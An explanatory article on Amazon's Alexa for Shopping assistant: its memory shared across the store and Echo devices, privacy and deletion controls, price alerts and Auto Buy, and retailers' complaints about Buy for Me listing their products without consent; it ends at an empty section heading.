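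Retail Dive reported in May that keyword searches still led to a traditional results page. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData told the publication that AI would be only one of the ways people shop, and that retailers would keep investing in search. Brad Jashinsky, an analyst at Gartner, expected the assistant's prominent position and the familiar Alexa name to bring it more users than Rufus had. If Jashinsky is right, a place in the assistant's answers will become worth more to sellers, even if most people keep using keyword searches.

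## What the assistant knows about its users

Rufus's account memory covered what customers did and said in Amazon's store. They could ask Rufus what information it had saved and correct it, and Amazon planned to add their activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible. Alexa for Shopping also uses what people tell Alexa at home.

### What goes in

In the store, the assistant learns from a customer's orders, browsing, searches, saved lists, conversations and product reviews. Amazon gives the example of a customer who chats about their cat's favourite foods and gets suggestions for treats in the same flavours. The assistant can also infer preferences from purchases, so someone who regularly buys non-dairy milk may see other non-dairy products when shopping for groceries.

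The assistant also uses what customers tell their Echo devices at home. If a customer tells an Echo Show that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, the store could suggest flour and fermentation tools. In an example from the launch announcement, a customer asks an Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July. This gives Amazon the date of birth of a child who may never have used Alexa. A couple of weeks before the birthday, the shopping app suggests presents that suit his age and will arrive in time.

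Alexa+ can also use notes, calendars, emails, attachments and information from linked accounts, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. When a customer links an email account, Amazon stores details from the messages, such as contacts and upcoming events. The launch announcement doesn't explain how much of this information is available to Alexa for Shopping. Its examples involve only things people told Alexa directly, so it is unclear whether an emailed wedding invitation would affect the gifts the assistant suggests.

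Amazon said at launch that information also passes from the store to the home. With Alexa+, Amazon may also give relevant details from a customer's earlier interactions to other companies that make apps for Alexa, called skills. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer uses a music skill to create a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes on information from earlier discussions about snorkelling gear and beach destinations.

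By default, an Echo sends audio to Amazon only after it detects a wake word such as "Alexa" or someone presses a button. But when a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device can mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. A light shows when the Echo is recording.

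Amazon also sells AI wearables designed to listen to ordinary conversation, made by Bee, a company it bought in 2025. In October 2026, Bee announced that it would turn products people mention in conversation into shopping suggestions on Amazon.com (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*). Users have to opt in and pay for a Bee Pro subscription. Bee also announced a connection to Alexa+.

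### The dishwasher example

Amazon's example of the dishwasher with the flashing error code shows how the assistant can combine information from the two places. The search in the Amazon app includes the code, E07, and the type of appliance, but not the brand, which matters because another manufacturer might use the same code for a different fault.

The brand comes from the customer's earlier conversation on an Echo Show about detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. The customer's profile presumably connects that conversation to the search in the app.

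The assistant also needs the meaning of E07 on a Bosch, which isn't information about the customer. Amazon doesn't explain where the assistant got it. It could have come from a manual, a website or the language model's training.

Amazon doesn't give the exact wording of the earlier conversation either. The assistant can safely assume the customer owns a Bosch dishwasher if they said "my Bosch dishwasher". But if they only asked which pods suit a Bosch, they may have been buying them for their parents, and the assistant could then give confident advice about the wrong machine.

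Rufus might have had the brand on record if the customer had bought the dishwasher from Amazon or mentioned it in a chat. But many people buy large appliances elsewhere or move into a home that already has them. Amazon can therefore learn from Echo conversations about possessions it didn't sell. The customer in this example only resets the dishwasher, but the assistant could use the same information to recommend a replacement part.

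### Checking, correcting and deleting

Customers can ask the assistant "What do you know about me?" or open a page called About You in the app or on the website. Both let them correct details such as family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. Before Amazon created About You, customers could edit their browsing history and recommendation preferences, but had no single place to manage all of this.

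A separate page, Review Alexa History, shows what the customer asked and how Alexa replied, including in the store. The table lists the main controls and their limits, as described in Amazon's help pages.

| Control | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| About You | Shows details that Amazon uses for personalisation and lets the customer edit or remove them | Amazon doesn't say that removing a detail also deletes the order or conversation it came from |
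| Review Alexa History | Lets the customer read and delete requests, including shopping conversations | Amazon may keep preferences, records of product searches and records of what Alexa did |
| Automatic deletion | Deletes recordings, transcripts and typed requests 3 or 18 months after the last request in a chat | Amazon may keep the same other records |
| Not saving recordings | Deletes voice recordings once Alexa has processed them | Transcripts and typed requests remain for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat |
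| Microphone button on an Echo | Cuts the power to the microphones | Typed conversations, browsing and orders are unaffected |

The help page also advises customers not to share sensitive personal information with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when shopping. A customer who buys a blood glucose meter can avoid mentioning diabetes, but the order will still suggest it.

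Amazon handles spoken requests in the shopping app differently from those on an Echo. In the app, Amazon automatically deletes the recording after processing the request but keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. The settings for recordings and transcripts don't cover order history, and Amazon's Alexa FAQs give no time limit for keeping it.

Deleting a conversation may not erase what the assistant learned from it. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says the company may still retain information the customer provided, partly to remember preferences and personalise the service. If the dishwasher owner deletes the conversation about detergent pods, the assistant might therefore still associate the owner with Bosch. The owner could check About You, but Amazon doesn't say whether the page lists everything the assistant has inferred.

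Deletion can also take time, and Amazon may continue to use the data for personalisation until the deletion is complete. Amazon uses customers' interactions to train its models, and it may keep using systems trained on data that a customer later deletes. If a customer reports a problem or clicks the thumbs down icon next to a chat in the Alexa app, Amazon keeps a copy of the related text even if the customer deletes the original.

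### Can customers turn the sharing off?

Amazon apparently offers no single setting that would stop its store from using conversations with Alexa at home, or stop Alexa at home from using activity in the store. Neither Amazon's help page for the assistant nor its answers about how Alexa uses and deletes data mention one. A setting could exist elsewhere, but Amazon describes the shared memory as part of how the assistant works, not as an option.

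Customers can turn off interest-based ads on Alexa, but they may still receive personalised recommendations. They could also avoid discussing purchases with an Echo, or regularly delete what they have said to it, within the limits described above. Registering the Echo to a different Amazon account would presumably keep the two memories separate, since the assistant's memory depends on the profile, but customers would lose much of the convenience, such as hearing from the Echo that a laptop has dropped in price.

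### An Echo in a shared home

The store's website and app can identify a shopper by account and profile, as long as people don't use each other's. A shared Echo has to identify the person speaking. Customers can create a voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise them by a model of their voice, and some Echo devices with cameras can recognise faces.

Several adults can share one Alexa account. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, the owner invites the others, who create their own profiles and don't need the owner's password. They can use the Echo devices and manage shared features such as voice purchasing, but can't use their profiles to access Amazon's other apps or services. They would presumably use their own Amazon accounts to shop in Amazon's shopping app. Amazon doesn't explain whether what they tell the shared Echo would carry over to those accounts.

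Alexa+ doesn't support switching between accounts, so Amazon recommends that families either have each adult upgrade their own account or register all the household's devices to one account and create a profile for each person. The second option involves resetting the devices that move to that account.

Profiles don't keep everything private. Amazon warns that anyone using a customer's Alexa devices may be able to access notes the customer has asked Alexa+ to remember. Amazon doesn't explain in its FAQs which profile a conversation is added to when Alexa fails to recognise the speaker. If Alexa attributed a teenager's question about acne to a parent, the parent might start seeing skincare suggestions in the store.

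In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*, Amanda Caswell describes a related problem from before the merger. Her 10-year-old son asked Alexa+ to "Show recent orders", and without asking for a password or code, the device displayed and read out the presents she had bought for his birthday, including a football shirt.

Caswell recommends hiding product names in shopping notifications, setting up voice profiles and requiring a PIN for purchases. Hiding product names would help when Alexa announces parcels unprompted, but it might not have stopped the device from answering her son's question. A purchase PIN wouldn't have stopped that. Voice profiles seem more useful because they let Alexa distinguish between parent and child, provided it recognises the voice correctly.

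Parents can also turn on Amazon Kids, a children's version of Alexa, for a whole device. Everyone who uses that device then gets the children's version, with voice purchasing from Amazon turned off. If parents instead rely on a child's voice ID, the parental controls don't apply when Alexa doesn't recognise the child.

Choosing not to save recordings deletes the voice IDs on the account. A household that does this loses one of the main ways to keep its members' information separate on shared devices.

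### The 2023 settlement

Critics of Alexa often cite a case the US government brought over children's recordings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced the case on 31 May 2023. EPIC (2023), an American privacy group, traces it to a 2019 complaint from organisations including Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy.

The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, although the law allowed it to keep them only as long as reasonably necessary. It also alleged that Amazon sometimes failed to delete recordings, transcripts and location data when users asked. The FTC wrote that Amazon had deleted recordings in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles.

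Some of the allegations also concerned adults. For at least a year, 30,000 Amazon employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, and many had no business need for them, according to the FTC. Amazon discovered a problem with deleting location data in early 2018 but didn't fully fix it until early 2022.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. The court order also required it to delete children's profiles left unused for 18 months unless a parent wanted to keep them, and barred it from misrepresenting how it retains and deletes voice and location data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Amazon denied breaking the law and said it had consulted the FTC before launching the children's version of Alexa.

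The order still affects Amazon's policies, and the company's current FAQs describe the 18-month rule for children's profiles. According to the FTC, the settlement also bars Amazon from using voice data, location data and children's information to create or improve products after a customer has told it to delete that data. Amazon says it may keep systems it trained before the deletion, which seems compatible with the settlement but means a customer can't withdraw everything Amazon has learned from their data.

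In its reply to the settlement, Amazon said customers could choose not to have recordings or transcripts saved at all. But under the strictest setting now described in the FAQs, Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days unless the customer deletes them sooner.

### The end of local processing

On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that let some Echo devices process commands without sending the audio to Amazon. It told customers who had used the option that Alexa's new generative AI features needed Amazon's cloud.

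The change affected far fewer people than some criticism implies. The opt-out worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the language set to English. Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon moved those customers to the setting that deletes recordings after processing.

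Still, the two settings protect against different things, since deleting a recording later doesn't help someone who never wanted it to leave the house. Some Echo devices can carry out a few commands without an internet connection, such as turning on a light, but they send Amazon the recording once they reconnect. The Independent noted that customers who choose not to save recordings also lose voice ID and features that depend on it, such as personal calendar events, and called this a trade-off between privacy and functionality.

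### Objections to the new assistant

Much of the criticism concerns Alexa in general and predates Alexa for Shopping. In *Amazon Echo Dot*, the Mozilla Foundation objects to how much Amazon can collect about a person, including their shopping habits, what they watch on television, and when they lock their doors. Mozilla accepts that Amazon may not sell this information directly, but argues that it makes money by letting others use the information to target ads.

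Alexa for Shopping makes this objection more relevant because it uses information from the home to help sell things in Amazon's store. At launch, Axios raised the narrower concern that the service relies heavily on Amazon keeping people's shopping and conversation history across devices.

Amazon usually replies that customers have control. It points to the privacy dashboard and says they can review their conversations and correct what the assistant knows. In a general statement on privacy, Amazon adds that customers can delete recordings by telling Alexa to, and can decide whether people may review them to improve the service. But according to its FAQs, deletion by voice doesn't work in all circumstances, and Alexa can misinterpret the request.

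These controls are useful, but they mostly let customers remove information after Amazon has collected it. They don't help someone who wants a helpful Echo and a helpful shopping assistant without connecting the two. Amazon asks Bee users to opt in before it turns their conversations into shopping suggestions, so it could presumably offer a similar choice here.

### Privacy in the European version

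The most obvious difference in Europe was in Germany and Austria, where Amazon launched the assistant without its full personalisation across devices.

European Union law also gives people rights that don't depend on Amazon's settings. They can request a copy of their personal data, have it erased in many circumstances and object to some kinds of profiling. It is unclear whether Amazon has created a separate control over the shared memory in response to these rights. A German customer who wants to keep their store and Echo data separate could formally object, but Amazon could refuse in some circumstances.

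## Price alerts, automatic buying and scheduled tasks

Alexa for Shopping can use its information about customers to do some of their shopping for them. In Amazon's store, it can chart how a price has changed, send an alert, fill a cart or place an order automatically, even while the customer is asleep.

### Price history

Shoppers can see a product's past prices by tapping "Price History" on its page or asking the assistant. The history can cover the past 30, 90 or 365 days, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026). Amazon says the feature covers hundreds of millions of products, and suggests asking questions such as "Was it cheaper last Black Friday?"

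A full year of price history makes it easier to spot a false bargain. *That Black Friday 'deal' might cost the same as it did* (Komando, 2026) gives the example of an air fryer with a "40% off" sticker that cost the same in August. A 90-day chart viewed on Black Friday would start on 29 August and miss almost the whole summer.

The chart can also mislead in the other direction, according to *Label Prime Day prices on Alexa for Shopping price history chart*, a post on Amazon's seller forum. The seller describes a product that normally costs $259.99 but fell to $223.19 for Prime Day. The chart doesn't label the lower price as a Prime Day offer, so shoppers may take it for the normal price and wait for it to return. The seller has an interest in shoppers not waiting, but a label would also help shoppers judge how long the wait might be.

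### Alerts

Shoppers can say "Alert me when this drops to $50" on a product page, or ask for deals on a type of product, such as noise-cancelling headphones, and get daily updates. They can also set deal alerts for a whole saved list. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* recommends turning on the app's notifications first, and suggests that alerts can help people slow down impulse buys.

A newer feature, Update Me When, tracks events other than price changes. The assistant checks Amazon and the wider web, and notifies the customer when, for example, an author releases a book or an artist announces a tour. This is harder than comparing two prices because the software has to find the news and determine whether it is relevant. A mistaken alert does little harm, though, since the feature doesn't buy anything.

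### Filling the cart

The assistant can search a customer's past orders to respond to requests such as "add my regular dog treats". This is fairly easy if the customer always buys the same treats, but if someone who has bought three kinds of protein bar asks for "my favorite protein bars", the assistant has to choose among them. If an item is unavailable, it can suggest an alternative.

Scheduled Actions let the assistant carry out shopping tasks without a new request each time. Customers can set one up by tapping the "+" icon beside the message bar or by asking the assistant, for example, to restock paper towels every month or suggest presents before a birthday. The assistant either notifies the customer or adds items to the cart, but the customer still has to check out.

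*Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) contrasts Scheduled Actions with Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older programme for repeat orders. Subscribe & Save places orders automatically at intervals the customer chooses and gives a discount of at least 5%. With a Scheduled Action, the customer has to act for the order to be placed, so a customer who does nothing skips that month but risks running out of a product such as dog food.

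Some Scheduled Actions require a lot of judgment from the assistant. For "healthy kids' snacks", it has to decide what counts as healthy and which products to pick. An automatic order for a particular pair of headphones requires much less judgment, but a mistake costs money immediately.

### The sunscreen instruction

The sunscreen request in Amazon's launch announcement is a Scheduled Action with two conditions:

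1. The sunscreen costs $10 or less.
2. The customer last bought it at least two months ago.

The assistant adds the sunscreen to the cart if both conditions are true and waits otherwise. Suppose a customer last bought the sunscreen on 20 April and gives the instruction on 1 June. The prices below are invented.

| Date | Price | Two months since the last purchase? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
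| 1 June | $13.49 | No | Nothing |
| 12 June | $9.80 | No | Nothing, because it is too soon |
| 24 June | $11.25 | Yes | Nothing, because it is too expensive |
| 3 July | $9.95 | Yes | The assistant adds the sunscreen to the cart |
| 5 July | $12.75 | Yes | The sunscreen is still in the cart, but costs more than $10 |

An automatic order at $10 would have gone through on 12 June, when the customer presumably still had sunscreen left. The Scheduled Action avoids that, but the customer has to check out before the price rises again, because putting an item in the cart doesn't normally fix its price.

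The second condition also depends on what Amazon counts as a purchase. The assistant can check Amazon orders, but it would have no record of a bottle from the local pharmacy unless the customer mentioned it. It might also not count a larger bottle of the same sunscreen if that is listed separately. If the customer makes the action recurring but leaves the first bottle in the cart, both conditions could be true again the next time the price falls, so the assistant would also need to check the cart to avoid adding a second bottle.

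The price condition can go wrong even when the number is correct:

- **Seller:** Several sellers may offer the same sunscreen, and the $10 offer could come from one the customer doesn't trust.
- **Pack size:** A 5-ounce tube at $13.49 costs about $2.70 an ounce. If the listing changes to a 3-ounce tube at $9.95, the price satisfies the rule, but the sunscreen now costs about $3.32 an ounce.
- **Delivery:** A $9.95 tube with $4.99 delivery costs $14.94, more than the original tube with free delivery.

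Amazon doesn't explain in its launch announcement how the assistant handles these cases. The main advantage of a Scheduled Action over an automatic order is that a careful shopper would probably notice such cases at checkout.

### The terms of Auto Buy

The assistant can place an order on a direct command. Amazon's help page for Alexa+ lists "Buy [item] now" and "Check out my cart" among the available commands. With Auto Buy, the customer instead gives the instruction in advance, and the order may follow months later.

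In late 2025, Amazon offered Auto Buy to Prime members only. It charged their default payment method, sent the item to their default address, and notified them once it had placed the order. They then had 24 hours to cancel the order free of charge. Auto Buy requests lasted six months unless the customer cancelled them sooner.

When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested Auto Buy, the shopper had to confirm the price and tick a box before Rufus would accept the request. Amazon said the software then checked prices every 30 minutes. Confirming the price matters for an instruction such as "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", because if the headphones list at $100 but sell for $85, 30% off could mean $70 or $59.50.

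Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026), in *Amazon*, a post on Slickdeals, listed several more limits in January:

- Auto Buy worked only for items Fulfilled by Amazon, meaning that Amazon stores and ships them, sometimes for another seller.
- A customer could have one active request per item, for one unit, and up to 200 requests in total.
- Coupons and promotional discounts didn't apply.

Auto Buy's main terms seem to have survived the change from Rufus. Amazon's help page for Alexa for Shopping doesn't give terms for Auto Buy, and Amazon's October 2026 feature guide confirms only that Auto Buy uses the default payment method. But in November, Komando still described it as a Prime feature with a six-month limit and 24 hours to cancel.

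It isn't entirely clear how the 24-hour cancellation window fits with Amazon's ordinary rules. According to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*, customers can cancel an item that Amazon ships only before it enters the shipping process, which can happen well within a day. The fine print that Modern Retail saw gave users "24 hours to cancel before it ships", which suggests that Amazon holds these orders back. Customers who miss the notification can still return the item under the normal rules, according to Resell Calendar's *Amazon Rolls Out Auto-Buy Feature for Prime Members*.

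The six-month limit also makes Auto Buy less useful for the rarest discounts. If someone sees the $223.19 Prime Day price on the chart in August and sets it as a target, the request will expire in February. If the seller is right that the price returns only once a year, Auto Buy won't place the order.

### What could go wrong with an automatic order

Most criticism of Auto Buy is about what might go wrong, and none of it documents a wrong order. Modern Retail questioned whether shoppers would trust the assistant not to buy something they had only looked at out of curiosity, and whether they would realise too late that they no longer wanted garden tools they had asked it to watch months earlier. Komando warned that an air fryer someone wanted in November could arrive in May.

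A more definite drawback is that Auto Buy doesn't clip coupons. Suppose a blender costs $50 and has a $10 coupon on its page. A shopper who clips the coupon pays $40, while one who set Auto Buy to a $50 target pays $50. A price alert set at $50 would have let the second shopper return to the page and clip the coupon before buying.

Auto Buy may also switch sellers. *Amazon Auto Buy Revolution*, a post on a software vendor's blog, says that when the price reaches the target, Auto Buy orders from whichever seller holds the Buy Box. The Buy Box is the offer behind the main purchase button on a product page. Auto Buy covers only items that Amazon ships, so an unexpected delivery charge is less likely than with the sunscreen, but the customer can't check the seller before the order is placed.

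Some shoppers suspect that Amazon could exploit their target prices. One person who replied to the Slickdeals post compared Auto Buy to an auction in which Amazon briefly lowers the price, makes the sale and raises it again. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Launches Auto Buy Feature (Auto Buy When Item Hits Set Price)* describes a hypothetical merchant selling at $40 to everyone whose target is above that, without lowering the price on the product page. Neither offers evidence that this has happened. But Amazon can learn from a target price roughly how much a particular customer is willing to pay, which it can't learn from an ordinary purchase.

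PYMNTS's Prime Day article *Amazon Gives Alexa 96 Hours to Prove AI Can Sell* reported that consumers are more comfortable with AI making recommendations than payments. Auto Buy was also hard to find at first, and Kaziukėnas doubted in Modern Retail that many people would discover it inside the chatbot. Amazon has since put it on product pages, according to Resell Calendar.

### The 20% saving

Amazon said in its late-2025 article that customers using Auto Buy were saving an average of 20% per purchase, but it didn't say what price the savings were measured against.

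For example, a pair of headphones with a list price of $100 might sell for $85 when the customer makes the request, after dropping to $80 a month earlier. If Auto Buy then orders them at $80, the customer saves 20% compared with the list price, about 6% compared with the price on the day of the request, and nothing compared with the previous month's low. The 20% figure is a poor measure of what Auto Buy saved, because anyone buying at $85 would already have saved 15% off the list price.

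The average would also be partly circular if Amazon measured savings against the price on the day of the request, because customers choose their own target prices and Auto Buy doesn't order until the price reaches the target. If everyone asked for 20% off, every completed order would save at least 20%. EcomCrew's *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You* makes the related point that the figure reflects shoppers who hunt for deals and are willing to wait.

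Expired requests don't lower the average either, because they never become purchases. Someone might wait six months for a vacuum cleaner to drop to $60, give up and pay $90, and Amazon's figure wouldn't include that purchase. A fairer test would compare what people with Auto Buy requests eventually paid, including those who gave up, with what similar people paid using price alerts alone. Amazon hasn't published such a comparison. The 20% figure is believable as the average saving on completed orders, but it doesn't show that a new user would save 20%.

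### Sellers and Black Friday

Amazon's 2026 Black Friday sale ran from 19 to 30 November. Rijo (2026) reported before the sale, in *Amazon's Black Friday Week runs Nov 19-30*, that Amazon would release deals at midnight and 8 a.m. Pacific time on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. With Auto Buy, a shopper in New York doesn't have to be awake at 3 a.m., when the midnight deals are released, to buy something before it sells out.

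A price cut could bring sellers a burst of orders from shoppers who had already set up Auto Buy requests. Suppose 300 shoppers have asked Auto Buy to order a $100 blender when its price falls to $80. If the seller cuts the price to $80 at midnight, those orders should arrive within about 30 minutes if there is enough stock. The seller might credit an advertising campaign that started the same night, although the shoppers had decided to buy weeks earlier.

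Amazon's tools show sellers how many customers subscribe to their products through Subscribe & Save, but not how many have set up Auto Buy or Scheduled Actions, according to Intentwise's *How is AI auto-buying impacting Subscribe & Save numbers?* (August 2026). Intentwise, which sells analytics software, suggests looking at five years of purchase records instead. It says that if subscriptions fall but repeat purchases hold steady, many customers have probably moved to Alexa. Those customers could equally have started reordering by hand. Intentwise also describes Scheduled Actions as automatic purchases, whereas Amazon says the customer still has to check out.

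Without this data, no one outside Amazon can measure the effect of Auto Buy on sellers during Black Friday 2026, and Rijo's article came out a week before the sale began. Will Haire, who runs the marketing agency BellaVix, told Modern Retail in 2025 that using Auto Buy felt "a bit like handing the casino your credit card", but thought easier checkout would benefit both Amazon and sellers. A commenter on Slickdeals expected sellers to lose impulse purchases, because people who set a target of $80 for a blender may stop looking at it when they might otherwise have bought it for $85.

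### The account tasks added in October 2026

Amazon announced the assistant's 100-plus everyday actions on 29 October 2026, for US customers in the app and on the website, according to Walk-Morris (2026), in *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions*. Amazon's examples fall into several groups:

| Area | What a customer can ask for |
|---|---|
| Lists and registries | Create a shopping list, or add a group of items to a baby registry |
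| Subscriptions | Skip the next Subscribe & Save delivery, or change it to every three months |
| Deliveries and refunds | Update delivery instructions, or find out where a refund is |
| Billing and memberships | Ask about an unrecognised charge, or when an Audible subscription renews |

Some of these actions weren't entirely new. By late 2025, Rufus could already answer questions about billing and refunds, and help customers change or cancel an order. Walk-Morris describes the actions as more than 100 additional capabilities, and Mangalam (2026), in *Amazon’s Alexa can now manage shopping lists, subscriptions, and check refund status*, also counts them as new. In its feature guide, Amazon says only that the assistant "can now handle" more than 100 actions, so the number may include some it could handle before.

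Many of these tasks save customers a search through Amazon's menus, and several only involve looking something up. A wrong answer about a renewal date is annoying but easy to check, while changing a subscription carries more risk. If a customer who subscribes to both coffee and nappies says "Change my delivery to every three months", the assistant has to work out which one they mean, and a mistake could leave the customer short of nappies. Amazon's guide doesn't specify whether the assistant asks for confirmation before it makes such a change.

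The billing help may be especially useful to Auto Buy customers. Someone who set a target price in November and forgot about it could well see a charge in May that they don't recognise.

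## Buying from other retailers through Amazon

Auto Buy places orders only in Amazon's own store. For products that Amazon doesn't sell, the assistant has two other features, which Amazon began testing in 2025. Shop Direct lists other retailers' products in Amazon's search results, with a button that leads to the retailer's website. Some of these listings also have a Buy for Me button. When a customer taps it, Amazon's software places the order on the retailer's website while the customer stays in Amazon's app.

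Amazon launched Shop Direct in February 2025, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon expands Shop Direct with three new partners* (2026). In April, it began offering Buy for Me to some US customers with a limited number of brands. By late 2025, Rufus could show buttons for both when someone asked for a particular brand, and Alexa for Shopping took them over in May 2026. The assistant has since reached several other countries, but Schock's *Amazon Shop Direct* (2026) reports that Shop Direct was still only for US customers in early November.

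Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president of core shopping, told Retail Brew that Amazon wants every shopping trip to start in its store, even if it ends in another one. She also thought that an AI assistant limited to one store's products wouldn't be very useful.

### One order from start to finish

If a customer asks for a Jenni Kayne sweater, one of Amazon's sample requests, and Amazon doesn't stock it, Amazon first needs a listing to show. It originally made these listings from public information on retailers' websites. Amazon says in its merchant FAQ, quoted by Morton in *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, that retailers control the prices and pictures but that it may change titles and descriptions. Since March 2026, retailers have also been able to send Amazon a product feed, a continually updated record of their catalogue, prices and stock.

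The customer taps the sweater and sees a product page in Amazon's app, much like the pages for items Amazon sells. Tapping Buy for Me opens an Amazon checkout page, where the customer confirms the delivery address, tax, shipping cost and payment method. Amazon's system checks the retailer's website to confirm that the sweater is in stock and the price is right, according to GeekWire.

Amazon's software then goes through the retailer's checkout and enters the customer's name, address and payment details. At launch, Amazon said its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude supported this process. Amazon says these details are encrypted, but presumably that protects them only in transit, since the retailer has to read the address to ship the order.

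Many websites blocked shopping agents as bots, and the agents that got through struggled to shop accurately, according to The Information. Most other companies have given up on agents that use a shop's website as a person would, but Amazon still uses them.

Amazon generates an email address for the order and gives it to the retailer in place of the customer's own. The address looks like gibberish followed by an Amazon domain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), which describes the arrangement. The retailer sends the receipt, and Amazon presumably forwards it. The customer can track the purchase in a separate tab of their Amazon orders, but the retailer delivers it and handles any return, exchange or question.

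Amazon therefore knows what the customer bought, what it cost and where it was delivered. The company says it can't see the customer's other orders from the same retailer. It learns less from Shop Direct, because the customer pays on the retailer's website and Amazon can't track whether a visit ends in a purchase, according to Modern Retail.

Amazon takes no commission on Buy for Me orders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026). Amazon might start charging later. In March, Doerr declined to discuss how the company might make money from the programme. Schock points out that retailers may already have to pay the company that supplies their feed.

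### Retailers who never signed up

Angie Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, in 2016 and has avoided selling on Amazon ever since. In late December 2025, she noticed unusual orders from Amazon email addresses, then found her catalogue in Amazon's store. Amazon had "essentially turned us into drop shippers for them, against our will", she says in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). Drop shippers are businesses that send out goods another shop has sold.

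Chua posted a video about it on 28 December, which prompted other owners to look for their own products. Amanda Stewart found the whole catalogue of about 4,000 products from Mochi Kids, her children's clothing brand in Salt Lake City. She had received around 16 orders through Buy for Me since November and had fulfilled some before she realised where they came from. Emi Moon, who founded the digital art brand Peachie Kei, found that Amazon had listed even her gift cards.

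Some of the listings were wrong. One of Chua's vinyl stickers appeared with a photo of trousers, which she has never sold. She accused Amazon of using AI-generated pictures, but Amazon says it doesn't generate images of brands' products. It is unclear where the photo came from. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell, according to SiliconANGLE.

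Chua also received orders for products that were out of stock or that she had deleted from her website, and she had to cancel several orders and refund the customers. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account of its stock checks, because a check of her website just before each order should have caught a deleted product.

Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York who sells paper goods, keeps her wholesale prices behind a password and requires shops to submit a tax certificate before they can order. She was still able to buy one of her own wholesale products through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, they would get the wholesale price without paying sales tax, and Gorin might owe the tax. Amazon says it uses public information, so it is unclear how its software found the product.

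An unwanted listing can also cause trouble between a retailer and the brands it stocks. Mochi Kids stocks clothes from an independent brand that doesn't allow its retailers to sell on Amazon. When the brand saw its products there, Stewart had to explain that she hadn't listed them.

Other complaints concern what happened after the sale. An anonymous Shopify merchant quoted by Morton had received eight Buy for Me orders in a month. Half of the customers had called to ask for tracking information, apparently because shipping notices sent to the generated addresses weren't reaching them. One customer was annoyed that the shop didn't offer free return labels.

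Another merchant reported a chargeback rate of 28%, the share of orders that customers had disputed with their card companies. The merchant had received only a dozen or so orders, so this probably means three or four disputes. A dispute could start when a customer who thinks of the purchase as an Amazon order doesn't recognise a small shop's name on their card statement.

The number of retailers that objected is unclear. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and more than 180 businesses contacted her. Both figures are a small fraction of the 400,000 merchants Amazon counted in March, but many of the others may not have known they were listed, since even Stewart, who had 16 orders, found out only from Chua's video.

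### Amazon's reply and what it changed

Amazon replied that it was still testing both features, that they brought businesses new customers, and that the feedback had been positive. It said any business could opt out by email and that it would remove the business's products promptly. At the launch of Buy for Me, Amazon had said that "brands have the choice if they want to participate", but in practice it listed many brands first, and those that objected had to opt out.

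Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst, called this "very unlike Amazon", which normally has brands apply, invites them, or lets them create their own listings. Some critics also considered it hypocritical because Amazon objects when other companies' agents shop in its store.

The Artisans Cooperative published a template email that members could use to ask Amazon to remove all of their products. It names the shop and states that the writer owns it. Amazon took several days to remove Chua's products, according to PaymentsJournal's *Retailers Fight Back Against Amazon’s AI Shopping Program*. She said it left behind incomplete listings with jumbled titles made of keywords from the originals. She worried that these would draw searches away from her own website.

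On 11 March 2026, Amazon began accepting product feeds through three companies that many retailers already used to send their catalogues to other sites. This should reduce errors like the ones Chua found, because the retailer supplies the prices and stock levels. Amazon also promised a portal for retailers that don't use such a company, and had launched it by early November as the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace. A retailer creates an account, verifies its website and connects its catalogue. It can then check which of its products are visible to customers. Retailers can leave at any time.

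These changes improve accuracy more than they address consent. Doerr told Modern Retail that feeds give Amazon complete data without "having to go source that ourselves" from the public internet, which suggests that Amazon would keep collecting data that way for retailers without a feed. When Amazon announced the feeds, it still directed retailers to a page about opting out.

Amazon's figures support this. Shop Direct already had more than 400,000 merchants when Amazon announced the feeds, so the feeds can't account for them. In November 2025, Amazon said Buy for Me covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000. By March it covered tens of millions, so Amazon expanded it about twentyfold or more during the same winter that retailers were complaining.

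Amazon may also want to gather data on virtually every product for sale. On 13 November 2026, Reuters reported on an internal Amazon document about a project called World Product Graph, which would collect this data partly from brands that contribute it and partly by crawling other retailers' websites. The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*. Reuters couldn't determine whether Amazon would need permission in every case. Amazon replied that draft, outdated documents often give an incomplete picture and that this one didn't necessarily reflect its current plans.

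### Is it worth it for the retailer?

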